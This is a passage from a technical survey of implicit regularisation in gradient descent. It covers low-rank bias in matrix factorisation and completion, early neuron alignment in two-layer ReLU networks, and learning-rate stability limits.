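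The theorem bounds the error at a particular step, so it does not show whether longer training would increase the error. The earlier paper *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) found that early stopping is unnecessary when the initial weights are small enough, because its error bound holds for a number of steps that grows as α shrinks. Its analysis also covers mini-batches, provided each batch satisfies the isometry condition by itself.

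### Nuclear norm or rank

With enough well-spread measurements, the lowest-rank matrix that fits them also has the lowest nuclear norm, so recovering it doesn't show whether training tends toward low rank or low nuclear norm. Researchers have disagreed about what happens with fewer measurements.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that gradient flow from vanishingly small weights finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved it for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order. Such matrices share a set of eigenvectors, so training that starts from a multiple of the identity changes only the strengths along those fixed directions. This reduces the problem to the diagonal model, whose l1 penalty corresponds to the nuclear norm because the nuclear norm is the l1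 norm of the singular values. But in symmetric completion, the measurements of two entries in the same row generally don't commute, so the proof doesn't cover most completion problems.

The wider conjecture rested on experiments. Gunasekar and colleagues tested up to 150,000 small completion problems, covering all 15 ways to observe four entries of a symmetric 3-by-3 matrix and a grid of values for each. When gradient descent started from small values, most solutions had nearly the minimum nuclear norm. In some larger experiments, the norm stayed visibly above the minimum, which they said might be due to the finite starting size, numerical error or a flaw in the conjecture. On a set of about 100,000 film ratings, gradient descent reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, above the minimum of 8,391, but its test error was 0.263, lower than the minimum-norm solution's 0.288.

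Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) examined that gap in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. They completed random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10 using products of two, three or four factors. When there were too few known entries for nuclear-norm minimisation to succeed, gradient descent found matrices with a higher nuclear norm, a lower effective rank (a smooth version of the rank) and a smaller reconstruction error than nuclear-norm minimisation did. They also showed that the proof for commuting measurements works at any depth, although depth clearly changed their experimental results. They took this as a sign that the commuting case is a poor guide to the general one.

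They instead followed the singular values during training. For N factors that start balanced, each singular value σ of the product changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N), times the strength of the remaining error in its direction. With two factors the exponent is 1, which gives the exponential growth above. With three it is 4/3, so small components lag even further behind. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, if both components of the product start at 10^−8, the weaker one has grown about 670-fold with two factors but only 3.4-fold with three by the time the stronger one reaches ordinary size. Reaching that point takes about 155 units of time with three factors, compared with 3.3 with two.

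Depth therefore reduces the need for tiny weights. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, lowering the initial weights' standard deviation below 10^−3 still changed the results for two factors but not for three. Weight normalisation, which separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, may also reduce this need. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) cites work in which weight-normalised models kept their low-rank bias across starting scales.

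Li and colleagues proposed replacing the conjecture with an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning. It first finds the best rank-1 matrix that gradient descent can reach. If errors remain, it adds a tiny second component in the direction that reduces the loss fastest and trains both components together. It keeps adding components this way until the fit is exact. They proved that gradient flow from vanishing initial weights follows the first stage of this algorithm, provided that one direction is strictly strongest at the start. If that stage ends with an exact fit, gradient flow ends there too. Gradient flow also follows the later stages under further assumptions about how training approaches each intermediate solution.

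This gave them a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture. They state it for a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix, but it amounts to completing a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (1, 100) and (100, ?). The rank-1 completion puts 10,000 in the empty place and has a nuclear norm of 10,001. Putting 1 there instead gives rank 2 and a nuclear norm of only 200, the smallest possible. Gradient flow from vanishing weights chooses 10,000. (In the 4-by-4 version, the two nuclear norms are 20,002 and 400.)

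Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled out every other norm as well. Their matrix has rows (?, 1) and (1, 0), where ? is the missing entry. Every completion has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2, but as the missing entry grows, the smaller singular value tends to zero and the matrix approaches rank 1. In a balanced product of two or more factors, a singular value that starts above zero never reaches zero, so the determinant of the product cannot change sign. If the determinant starts positive, the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two. As training brings those two towards 1 and the bottom-right entry towards 0, the top-left entry has to grow without limit. When the bottom-right entry is 0.01, the top-left entry must be above about 100. Every norm therefore goes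 to infinity while the effective rank falls towards 1.

Random starting weights give a positive determinant half the time, and shrinking them doesn't change the sign. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss goes to zero for two factors starting at a multiple of the identity, and found the same in experiments with other starts and depths. The missing entry goes to infinity only because one observed entry is exactly zero. If that observed entry is 0.01 instead, filling in 100 gives a rank-1 matrix, and by the same argument training pushes the missing entry to at least 100. As the observed entry shrinks to zero, the value needed for rank 1 grows to infinity, so the divergence is an extreme case of training towards a low-rank solution.

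All these accounts attribute the preference for low rank to gradient descent, but it could also arise because most weights that fit the data produce low-rank matrices. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* by drawing weights at random until a set fit the data. They proved that as the factors get wider, this procedure ends up predicting no better than a single draw made without looking at the data. Gradient descent from a small start still did well in their experiments. As the number of normalised linear factors grew, however, random draws improved until they recovered the target perfectly. Good predictions therefore depend on gradient descent in wide, shallow products, but the architecture may be enough in very deep ones.

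The nuclear-norm conjecture is false in general, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states. Minimum rank does not fully replace it, because a greedy procedure may not find the lowest possible rank, and for some patterns of observed entries it reliably fails to.

### Which entries are observed

Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, found that the positions of the observed entries largely decide which preference appears. What matters is whether the entries are connected, as the seven entries of a rank-1 matrix had to be: steps along rows and columns must link every observed entry to every other. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with three matrices, each of which adds one entry to the one before:

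| Rows of the matrix | Pattern | Result from small weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ?), (3, ?, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Disconnected, with a gap in one block | Neither lowest rank nor lowest nuclear norm |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Disconnected, complete blocks | Lowest nuclear norm, but not lowest rank |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (6, ?, 5) | Connected | Lowest rank, but not lowest nuclear norm |

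Separate blocks involve different rows of A and different columns of B, so errors in one block don't affect the weights behind another, and the blocks train as independent problems. In the matrix with a gap, the top-left block is connected on its own, and its low-rank solution fills the missing entry with 2 × 3 = 6. The lowest nuclear norm would require a 1 instead. The isolated 5 then adds a second component, although a rank-1 completion of the whole matrix exists.

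Another of their examples shows what becomes of the entries between blocks. The corners of a 3-by-3 matrix are 1, 3, 3 and 9, the centre is 5, and the other four entries are missing. In the corner block, the rows of A and the columns of B all line up with one direction h in the hidden space, which the starting weights determine through the sum of Aᵀu and Bv. The row and column behind the 5 line up with another direction, k. As the starting scale goes to zero, training therefore ends at

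| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c√5 | 3 |
| c√5 | 5 | 3c√5 |
| 3 | 3c√5 | 9 |

where c is the cosine of the angle between h and k. This matrix has a nuclear norm of 15 for every c, which is the minimum, but it has rank 1 only if c is 1 or −1. With independent normal starting weights, all values of c between −1 and 1 are equally likely. Multiplying the weights by a smaller α leaves the angle unchanged, so the missing entries stay random however small the start. Bai and colleagues saw this in their runs, where the solutions became symmetric as the weights shrank but continued to differ between seeds. Greedy low-rank learning would set c to 0 every time, so its equivalence with gradient flow fails here.

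Connected patterns behaved very differently. One target was a 4-by-4 matrix with a single missing entry, which has rank 3 only if that entry is 1.2. Large initial weights almost always led to rank 4, and the fourth singular value shrank steadily as the starting variance fell from 1 to 10^−16. At the smallest variance, the loss fell in steps, with plateaus where the model was very close to the best rank-1 fit and then the best rank-2 fit.

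Bai and colleagues proved part of this picture and observed the rest. They proved that training reaches the minimum nuclear norm when the blocks are complete, provided that the limit as the initial weights shrink to zero exists and fits the data. For connected patterns, they proved that training reaches the minimum rank if it finds the best fit at each rank along the way. They did not prove that connected data make it do so, but observed this after checking every pattern of a 3-by-3 matrix and a selection of larger ones. Reaching the minimum rank also doesn't guarantee recovering the intended matrix, because several completions can share that rank, as the rank-2 completions of the connected matrix in the table do.

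### From random measurements to missing entries

The sensing theorem doesn't extend to completion, because measurements of single entries don't satisfy the restricted isometry property. For example, a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank 1, but all its measurements are zero.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent with Small Initialization for Unregularized Matrix Completion* (Ma and Fattahi, 2024) proves a separate guarantee for symmetric targets without negative eigenvalues. It assumes that each entry is observed independently with the same probability, and that the target is incoherent, meaning that its eigenvectors are spread over many coordinates, which excludes matrices with a few isolated large entries. Under these assumptions, gradient descent from a start of size α ends at a distance from the target proportional to α, and neither the speed nor the accuracy depends on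 how many extra columns the factor has. If the factor has exactly as many columns as the target's rank, the final error can be made arbitrarily small without shrinking α further.

The theorem requires of order dr^9 entries, with further factors for conditioning, incoherence and logarithms of d and 1/α. This is nearly the best possible dependence on d, but not on the rank r. For d = 100 and r = 3, which Ma and Fattahi used in their simulations, dr^9 is about 2 million, while the matrix has 10,000 entries. The theorem therefore explains how the requirement grows with the size of the matrix, but only the simulations show that the method works at this size.

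### Noise and the time to stop

Noise usually adds a weak component in every direction, so an exact fit no longer has low rank. *On the computational and statistical complexity of over-parameterized matrix sensing* (2021) found that, for a d-by-d matrix and a factor with k columns, the squared error is of order kdτ²/m, where m is the number of measurements and τ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the true rank r is known, the factor can have just r columns, and the error is of order rdτ²/m. For a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 3, a full-size factor with 100 columns would therefore have about 33 times the error of a factor with 3 columns.

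A better training procedure can avoid that penalty. *The Power of Preconditioning in Overparameterized Low-Rank Matrix Sensing* (2023) analysed gradient descent that rescales each step to speed up the weak directions. If the noise is not too large, this method reaches the best error any method can guarantee for the true rank from a small random start, up to factors that depend on the target's conditioning.

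Stopping early is another option, and a smaller starting scale leaves more time to do it. Suppose the diagonal example has a noise component of strength 0.1 in addition to the real components of strength 3 and 1. From α = 10^−2, the weaker real component is half grown at time 4.6 and the noise at time 35. From α = 10^−4, the times are 9.2 and 81, so the model contains the signal and almost none of the noise for much longer. If training continues until the fit is exact, the model learns the noise from either start.

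Two recent papers examine when that period begins and ends. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) solves the gradient flow equations for an overparameterised factorisation. The solution shows how small the starting variance must be for the components to appear one at a time, and when to stop training to get an approximation of a given rank. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) gives conditions on the target's eigenvalues under which a low-rank period exists in deeper products, and proves that the period persists when the target is perturbed. Its analysis starts every factor at the same multiple of the identity and fits a given matrix directly, so it doesn't cover noise combined with missing entries.

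## Two-layer ReLU networks: neurons align, and sometimes the network can no longer fit the data

A matrix factorisation that starts near zero grows first along the strongest direction in its data. Two-layer ReLU networks behave similarly, except that a ReLU neuron responds only to the examples that activate it, so neurons that start in different places can turn towards different directions. This early alignment usually leaves far fewer directions than neurons, which helps when the target is simple. If fitting the target requires a direction that no neuron covers any more, training can stop before the network fits the data, however wide the network is.

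### Why neurons turn before they grow

Let the network be f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x) and the loss half the mean squared error. A constant input of 1 can supply a bias. While the weights are tiny, the errors are again simply the labels, so under gradient flow each neuron follows

dw/dt = aD(w) and da/dt = w · D(w)

where D(w) is 1/n times the sum of yₖxₖ over the examples with w · xₖ > 0. This vector depends only on which examples activate the neuron, and therefore on the direction of w but not on its length.

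Gradient flow keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant. Suppose this difference is zero, so that the neuron is balanced, and write s for the length of w and u for its direction. If a is positive, then

du/dt = D(u) − (u · D(u))u and ds/dt = s(u · D(u))

The length s appears only in the second equation, so a neuron whose initial weights are a thousand times smaller grows a thousand times more slowly in absolute terms but turns just as fast. If a is negative, both right-hand sides change sign.

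As long as the same examples stay active, D is constant and the equations have an exact solution. If φ is the angle between u and D, then tan(φ/2) shrinks as e^(−‖D‖t). A neuron that starts at right angles to D comes within about 1.1° of it after 4.6/‖D‖ units of time, and its length grows about 50-fold in that time. If its initial length is 10^−4, it reaches only 0.005, so the network's output is still negligible. If its initial length is 10^−2, it reaches 0.5, and by then the errors have probably changed.

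The directions that attract neurons come from the correlation function

G(u) = u · D(u) = (1/n) Σₖ yₖ max(0, u · xₖ)

which measures how well a neuron pointing along u correlates with the labels. Neurons with a positive output weight climb G over the unit sphere, and those with a negative output weight descend it. Within a region where the active examples stay the same, G is linear, so the region has at most one critical direction, D or −D, and only if that vector lies inside the region.

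Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, turned this picture into a theorem for finite initial weights. They assume that, in a network of width m, each weight starts at λ/√m times a random number of ordinary size, and that each neuron's output weight is at least as large in magnitude as the length of its input weight vector. If G has no saddle points and λ is small enough, then after a time proportional to ln(1/λ) nearly every neuron either lies close to a critical direction or responds to no example. The exceptions are neurons that start almost exactly opposite to the direction they would otherwise turn toward. How small λ has to be depends on the data but not on the width.

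### The critical directions of three points

Boursier and Flammarion's experiments use three examples with one input: −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125, with labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With a bias, each neuron has two input weights, one for x and one for the constant, and its direction is an angle in that plane. A direct calculation gives D in every region:

| Angle of the neuron | Active points | Length of D | Angle of D |
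|---|---|---|---|
| −7° to 27° | Third | 0.27 | 83° |
| 27° to 37° | Second and third | 0.30 | 87° |
| 37° to 173° | All three | 0.71 | 111° |
| 173° to 207° | First and second | 0.50 | 126° |
| 207° to 217° | First | 0.46 | 127° |
| 217° to 353° | None | 0 | – |

D lies inside its own region only in the third row, so 111° is the only critical direction outside the inactive region. In the other active regions, D pulls a neuron with a positive output weight out of the region and towards the third row's region. According to the exact solution for φ, all of these neurons respond to all three points within about 3.1 units of time, whatever the initial scale. The 38% of neurons that start in the last row's region never move.

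The same outcome occurs whenever all labels are positive and every pair of input vectors, including the constant, has a positive inner product. In any region with active examples, D is a positive combination of inputs, so its inner product with every input is positive. D therefore lies in the region where all examples are active, and G has one critical direction.

### Where the idea came from

*Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) was the first paper to describe this alignment. It argues that, as the initial weights and the learning rate go to zero, a network with one hidden layer can learn only finitely many functions, which depend on the training data but not on the network's width. For K points on a line, each function is piecewise linear with at most 2K + 1 kinks.

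In one of their experiments, they trained a network with 200 neurons on five points in a zigzag, with labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. With large initial weights, the network fitted an irregular curve through the points. The curve became simpler as they shrank the same random initial weights, multiplying them by factors from 0.8 down to 0.2, and at 0.1 or less it looked like straight lines between neighbouring points. The kinks moved and lined up while the loss was still almost constant.

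Maennel and colleagues also noticed the problem illustrated by the three points. If all labels are positive and the inputs lie inside the unit ball, infinitesimal initial weights lead the neurons to align in a single direction. The network then acts like one neuron, which usually cannot fit the labels. They considered this limit too strict to describe practice, because with ordinary small weights the neurons have less time to turn, and a few remain in every region.

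The gathering of neurons around a few directions later became known as condensation. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* maps which initialisations lead to it. The network's output is divided by a factor α, its output weights start with standard deviation β₁ and its input weights with β₂. The two axes are the limits, as the width m grows, of

γ = −log(β₁β₂/α)/log m and γ′ = −log(β₁/β₂)/log m

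When γ is larger, each neuron contributes less to the output at the start. When γ′ is positive, the output weights start smaller than the input weights.

An order-of-magnitude calculation locates the two regions. For m neurons to fit labels of order 1 together, each has to contribute about 1/m. If they do this by changing their input weights, the relative change in those weights is about m^(γ−1), which vanishes as m grows if γ < 1. If they do it by changing their output weights, those weights grow to about m^(γ−1−γ′) times the size of the input weights. When that ratio vanishes, the input weights hardly move, because a² − ‖w‖² is conserved. The kernel region is therefore γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, and the condensed region is γ > 1 with γ′ < γ − 1.

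The standard LeCun and He initialisations are at (½, ½), and the usual scaling for tangent-kernel theory is at (½, 0), all in the kernel region. Xavier initialisation and the mean-field scaling, which divides the output by m, are at (1, 0), on the border between the regions. These positions assume that the number of inputs is fixed and the width goes to infinity.

The diagram's illustration uses four training points with one-dimensional inputs and 1,000 neurons with γ′ = 0. At γ = 0.5, the network interpolated the points with a jagged curve and its weights hardly moved. The mean-field scaling gave a smooth curve like a cubic spline. At γ = 1.75, the active neurons condensed onto a few directions and the fitted curve ran straight between the points. In a network without the divisor α, γ = 1.75 corresponds to initial weights of about 0.0024.

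The axes measure only powers of the width, so they miss constant factors. Boursier and Flammarion's weights, λ/√m, are at (1, 0) for every fixed λ, but their theorem is about what happens as λ shrinks. A standard deviation of 10^−4 at every width has γ = 0 and counts as the kernel regime, but that description is accurate only at widths far above 10^8.

### A linear target: every neuron aligns

In the three-point example, neurons have only one direction to align with because the labels are positive. For a linear target with symmetric inputs, there are two directions, and they are the ones the network needs to fit the target. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) proved in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* that neurons keep to these directions until the network fits the target. Their proof covers the target βθ · x, where θ has length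 1 and β is positive, with independent standard normal inputs and a network without biases.

Two neurons can represent this target exactly, since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. One has to point along θ with a positive output weight and the other along −θ with a negative one. With four or more neurons, there are infinitely many other exact fits. For example, the target x₁ in two dimensions is also the sum of two such pairs, one at +60° to the x₁ axis and one at −60°, if each neuron's strength, |a| times ‖w‖, is 1. This fit has zero loss on every possible input, so gradient descent would never leave it. Its total strength is 4, while an aligned fit needs only 2. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that the aligned fits are exactly those with the smallest total strength.

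The loss has no penalty that favours the aligned fits, so any preference for them must come from the path of training. For normally distributed inputs, averaging over all of them gives D(w) = βθ/2 for every w, whichever half of the inputs activates the neuron. All neurons with positive output weights therefore turn towards θ, and all the others turn towards −θ.

In the first phase, each neuron grows just as in the two-neuron tanh network. Let A be the size of its output weight and B the component of its input weights along the direction the neuron is turning toward. Only their half-sum (A + B)/2, the growing mode, increases. At the end of the phase, each neuron's strength is proportional to the square of its initial growing mode, so it again depends on the random initial weights.

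In the second phase the neurons grow to full size. Let P be the total strength of the neurons with one sign, divided by √m. P follows a logistic curve, growing at a rate proportional to P(β − P) until it reaches β. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the neurons stay aligned as they grow. Neurons on the same side stabilise one another, and neurons on opposite sides hardly interact because they respond to almost separate halves of the inputs.

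The training procedure updates both layers on one example at a time, drawn at random from a fixed data set. For an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, write L = log(1/ε) and q = d + log(16m/(δε)), where d is the number of inputs. Up to constants that the theorem leaves unspecified, the requirements are:

| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Examples | (d + log(1/δ)) L² log²(L/ε)/ε² |
| Steps | at most q²L⁴/ε³ |
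| Learning rate η | ε³√m/(βq²L³) |
| Initial strength of each neuron | βε⁴/√m |
| Initial direction | No more than 120° from the direction the neuron should turn to |

The two layers' weights must also start within a factor of 1.25 of each other in size, and each sign must have between a quarter and three quarters of the neurons. Every neuron then ends within an angle of order εL of its direction, and the root-mean-square error on new inputs is of order βε.

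With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, these conditions require more than 2,000 examples, even without the logarithmic factors, although 20 exact examples determine a linear target. With 1,000 neurons and δ = 0.1, the bound on the number of steps is about 33 million, without its constant.

The experiments needed much less time. With two inputs, 1,000 neurons and 2,000 examples, the largest angle first fell below 0.05 radians at step 3,540, and the loss on new inputs fell below 10^−6 at step 6,440. With 20 inputs and 4, 16 or 64 neurons, the growing modes at the start predicted each neuron's final share of the strength with a typical error of at most about 9%.

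Tsikouras and colleagues study training with a batch size of one rather than the full batch. The noise in single steps does not prevent alignment, because the weights barely change over long blocks of steps and the proof can average the noise over each block. The result covers only a linear target and a finite training time. They leave open what happens with richer targets and larger initial weights.

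### Three points that no width can fit

On Boursier and Flammarion's three points, alignment keeps the network from fitting the data. All the active neurons with positive output weights respond to all three points, so together they compute a straight line on them. As the neurons grow, this line approaches the least-squares line, 0.644 − 0.062x, which predicts 0.69, 0.67 and 0.64 for labels of 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its mean squared error is 0.175.

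Two neurons would be enough to fit the points exactly. One solution is

4 max(0, −0.475 − x) + 1.28 max(0, x + 0.5)

The trained network can't reach it or any other exact fit. The line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. A neuron with a negative output weight could lower the middle, but a ReLU neuron is active on a half-line, so one that is active at the middle point is also active at one end. The least-squares conditions imply that lowering the output at that end adds more loss than lowering the middle removes. Every neuron that has a negative output weight and is active at some but not all of the points therefore shrinks. A small positive neuron with its kink at −0.5 would grow and reduce the loss, but early alignment has left no positive neuron there.

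Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens at any width, including the infinite limit, for every data set in a small region around a similar configuration. The data points in their experiment lie outside that region, but the same thing happened. They trained 200,000 neurons from λ = 10^−3 using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 for two million steps, and the network settled on the least-squares line.

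The table of regions gives a rough idea of how small the initial weights must be for this failure to occur. Aligned neurons' contribution to the output grows as e^(1.43t), so it reaches ordinary size after about 1.4 ln(1/λ) units of time, which is 9.7 units for λ = 10^−3 and 3.2 for λ = 0.1. The positive neurons need up to 3.1 units to leave the other regions, so the failure should set in somewhere around λ = 0.1. This is only an estimate because the errors change during training.

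Earlier theorems showed that infinitely wide networks reach zero loss. Boursier and Flammarion explain that those proofs require neurons to cover every direction throughout training. Smooth activations guarantee this, as does ReLU with an infinite data set, but ReLU with finitely many examples does not.

If some output weights start smaller than the input weights, they can change sign during alignment, and the network then fits the three points. But starting with unbalanced layers doesn't always prevent this failure. In a second experiment, Boursier and Flammarion drew both layers independently, as practitioners usually do, and trained on 40 points labelled by a network of eight neurons. The trained network ended up equivalent to one with five neurons. It missed two small bumps in the target because no neurons remained in the narrow regions of directions that could have produced them.

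Training begins the same way when Chistikov and colleagues recover a single ReLU neuron. Their inputs all lie within 45° of the teacher neuron, so there is again only one critical direction. Their target needs only one, so this first phase leads to exact recovery. When the target needs two directions, the same phase prevents exact recovery.

### What follows early alignment

In networks that keep their options open, the first alignment is only one of several. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* describes the later ones for networks whose output scales as the L-th power of the weights. The weights first settle on a direction that is critical for a whole-network version of G. Let N be the value of that function at the critical direction, with all the weights scaled to total length 1. From a start of length δ, the network leaves zero after about

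ln(1/δ)/(2N) for L = 2, and δ^−(L−2)/(L(L−2)N) for L > 2

For chains of single weights, these formulas reduce to the waiting times given earlier. Training then approaches a saddle where only some neurons are active and the rest are still close to zero.

Near such a saddle, the small neurons behave as they did in the early phase, but with the errors left by the active neurons in place of the labels. They stay small for a long time and turn towards directions that correlate with these errors. *Neuron Pursuit* proves this under smoothness conditions on the activation. In its experiments, training then moved to another saddle with more active neurons, but nobody has proved this step for deep networks in general.

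The paper's algorithm imitates the process by starting with one neuron per layer, training the network, adding a neuron with well-chosen weights, and training again. On the three points, such an algorithm could place its second neuron where it would reduce the error. Ordinary training can use only the neurons it has after alignment, and with ReLU there may be none in the right region.

### The optimisation threshold

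More data can prevent even a very wide network from interpolating. When the inputs are orthogonal, which is possible only with no more examples than dimensions, G has on the order of 2^n critical directions, and the neurons of a wide network can align with many of them. As the number of examples grows far beyond the number of dimensions, G approaches its average over all possible inputs, which often has only a few critical directions.

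In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) worked this out for labels that are a linear function of the input plus noise. If the input distribution is symmetric, the average of D is the same vector for every neuron, close to half the target's coefficient vector. With n examples, D differs from this average by up to about √(d² log n / n). If that error is below a constant times 1/√d, the active examples stay on the right side of every neuron. This requires n of order d³ log d.

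Above that number of examples, and from weights with λ at most of order 1/d, the network converges to

f(x) = max(0, β₊ · x) − max(0, −β₋ · x)

where β₊ is the ordinary least-squares solution on the examples where the true function is positive, and β₋ the solution on the rest. The two are nearly equal, so the function is nearly linear. The result holds at any width, except for a probability of order d²/n + 2^−m. Boursier and Flammarion call the number of examples at which interpolation stops the optimisation threshold.

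Some of the assumptions are artificial. No input may lie close to the boundary where the true function changes sign, and each output weight must start at least twice as large as its neuron's input weights. The experiments dropped both conditions. They used normally distributed inputs in five dimensions, 10,000 neurons, noise with variance 0.09 and eight million steps of mini-batch training.

| Target and network | Interpolation stops near | Close to the best possible loss near |
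|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 inputs | 2,000–3,000 examples | 3,000 |
| Linear, 10 inputs | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Sum of five ReLU neurons, 5 inputs | 2,000 | 17,000 |

The first network had 60,000 weights, or 20 per example when trained on 3,000 examples, so it had ample capacity to fit the noise. With 500 examples it did fit the noise, and 69% of its neurons had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (in absolute value) with the least-squares solution. With 5,000 examples, 91% of its neurons had a similarity above 0.9.

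When the input dimension d doubled, the threshold where interpolation stopped grew by a factor of three to five, and the threshold where the network resembled least squares grew by a factor of about 27. The d³ growth in the theorem would give a factor of eight. Boursier and Flammarion interpret the first increase as roughly d³ growth, but approximate thresholds at only two values of d can't establish an exponent.

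The paper also gives two different initial variances for these experiments, 10^−5/m in the main text and 10^−5/√m in the appendix. At this width, the standard deviations are about 0.00003 and 0.0003.

Boursier and Flammarion tested whether the learning rate had been too large for training to settle at an exact fit. They restarted a network trained on 8,000 examples and reduced its learning rate from 0.01 to about 10^−8. The training loss stayed near 0.082, just below the noise variance, which suggests that training had stopped at a stationary point.

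The threshold also appeared with GeLU, a smooth activation common in language models, both with mini-batch training and with the optimiser Adam. These networks failed to interpolate even with 500 examples. In theory, an infinitely wide network with a smooth activation should interpolate, so 10,000 neurons are apparently too few for this result to apply.

### When fewer directions help and when they hurt

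With noisy labels, failing to interpolate is an advantage. If a network fits the noise exactly, its error does not go to zero as the dataset grows, at least when the input dimension d is fixed. For the least-squares solution, the excess error over the noise is of order d/n, where n is the number of training examples. Past the threshold, the network gets this benefit without early stopping, because it never goes on to fit the noise.

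When the labels are exact, alignment can only hurt the fit. Training misses a simple exact fit to the three points, and the student trained on 40 points fails to recover three of its teacher's eight neurons. Alignment is the same whether a low label in the middle of the data is noise or part of the target. If the label 0.1 was a measurement error and the true function is nearly constant, the straight line is the better estimate.

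When a target has several directions, a positive training loss does not necessarily mean that the network has learned it. In the table, for the sum of five ReLU neurons, the network stopped interpolating the training data near 2,000 examples, but the training and test losses both came close to the noise level only near 17,000.

Even where the network does fit the data, gathering on a few directions can be worse than keeping the initial random features. This is likely when no direction is special. Take the function f(x) = ‖x‖ in two dimensions, which equals 1 everywhere on the unit circle, and train a wide ReLU network without biases on the four points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Here

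G(u) = (|u₁| + |u₂|)/4

which is largest on the four diagonals. From tiny weights, the positive neurons gather there, in equal strength by symmetry. The network then fits all four examples but predicts only 0.71 at 45°, halfway between two of them.

In the kernel regime, the neurons keep pointing in all directions. For normally distributed weights of equal size in both layers, and an initial output of zero, the tangent kernel between two points on the circle at an angle ω is proportional to

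2(π − ω) cos ω + sin ω

Fitting the same four examples with this kernel gives a prediction of 0.88 at 45°, an error of 0.12, compared with 0.29 for the condensed network. Representing the function exactly requires infinitely many directions, but training from small weights produces only four, which depend on where the examples lie.

Maennel and colleagues found a related drawback on real images. To imitate training from infinitesimal weights, they trained a ReLU network greedily on subsets of MNIST, activating one neuron at a time until the network fitted the training set. Its test accuracy was close to that of ordinary training from small but finite weights when there were many training examples, but clearly lower when there were few.

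Averaging several greedy networks brought the accuracy closer to that of ordinary training. Maennel and colleagues suggest that a wide network from an ordinary small start may partly act as such an average, though they did not test this further. If they are right, taking the initial weights to the extreme small limit removes useful variety on these images, even though one might expect tiny weights to help most when there is little training data, as there is here.

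## Full-batch gradient descent and the choice of learning rate

Most of the theorems so far describe gradient flow, but experiments need a learning rate and a batch size, and both can change which solution training reaches. A large learning rate rules out some solutions, and mini-batch noise can act like a smaller initialisation scale.

### The stability limit

Close to a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature. A gradient step then gives

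x(t+1) = x(t) − ηSx(t) = (1 − ηS)x(t)

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/S. Above that limit, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. With many weights, gradient descent acts separately along each eigenvector of the second-derivative matrix, so the largest curvature, called the sharpness, sets the limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures of 20 and 1, for which the limit is 0.1. Gradient descent converges at a learning rate of 0.09, but at 0.11 it diverges along the direction with curvature 20 while still converging along the other.

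In the chain f = uv with target 1, the sharpness of any exact fit is u² + v². The balanced solution (1, 1) has a sharpness of 2, so gradient descent is stable there at learning rates up to 1. The solution (10, 0.1) has a sharpness of 100.01, which lowers the limit to about 0.02.

Gradient flow from (10, 0) ends very close to that second solution, because u² − v² stays constant. With finite steps it does not. If r is the current error uv − 1, multiplying out one update gives

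new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²)

As long as ηr is not too large, every step with an error moves the two weights towards balance. The change is negligible when steps are small, but when the sharpness is above the stability limit, the error grows and so does the change. In a run that starts at (10, 0) with a learning rate of 0.025, the error swings between positive and negative and reaches a size of 16.5 after eight steps. By then u² − v² has fallen far enough for the oscillation to die out, and the run ends at about (7.15, 0.14). The sharpness there is 51, below the limit of 80. With a learning rate of 0.05, a run from the same starting point diverges.

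A run from (0.0001, 0.0001) starts balanced and reaches (1, 1) at any learning rate below 1. In this model, tiny initial weights allow much larger learning rates than a large, unbalanced start, and these larger rates partly make up for the slow progress near zero.

All solutions of uv = 1 represent the same function, so here the learning rate changes only the weights. In models where different exact fits represent different functions, it can also change what the network learns. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry study this effect for mini-batch training in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*. Like full-batch gradient descent, mini-batch training can converge only to minima that are flat enough for its step size.

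### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that successful full-batch training usually does not stay in regions where the sharpness is below 2/η. They trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a very small learning rate, 2/600, the sharpness rose for almost the whole run but never reached the limit of 600. At a rate of 0.01, it rose to the limit of 200, and the weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction.

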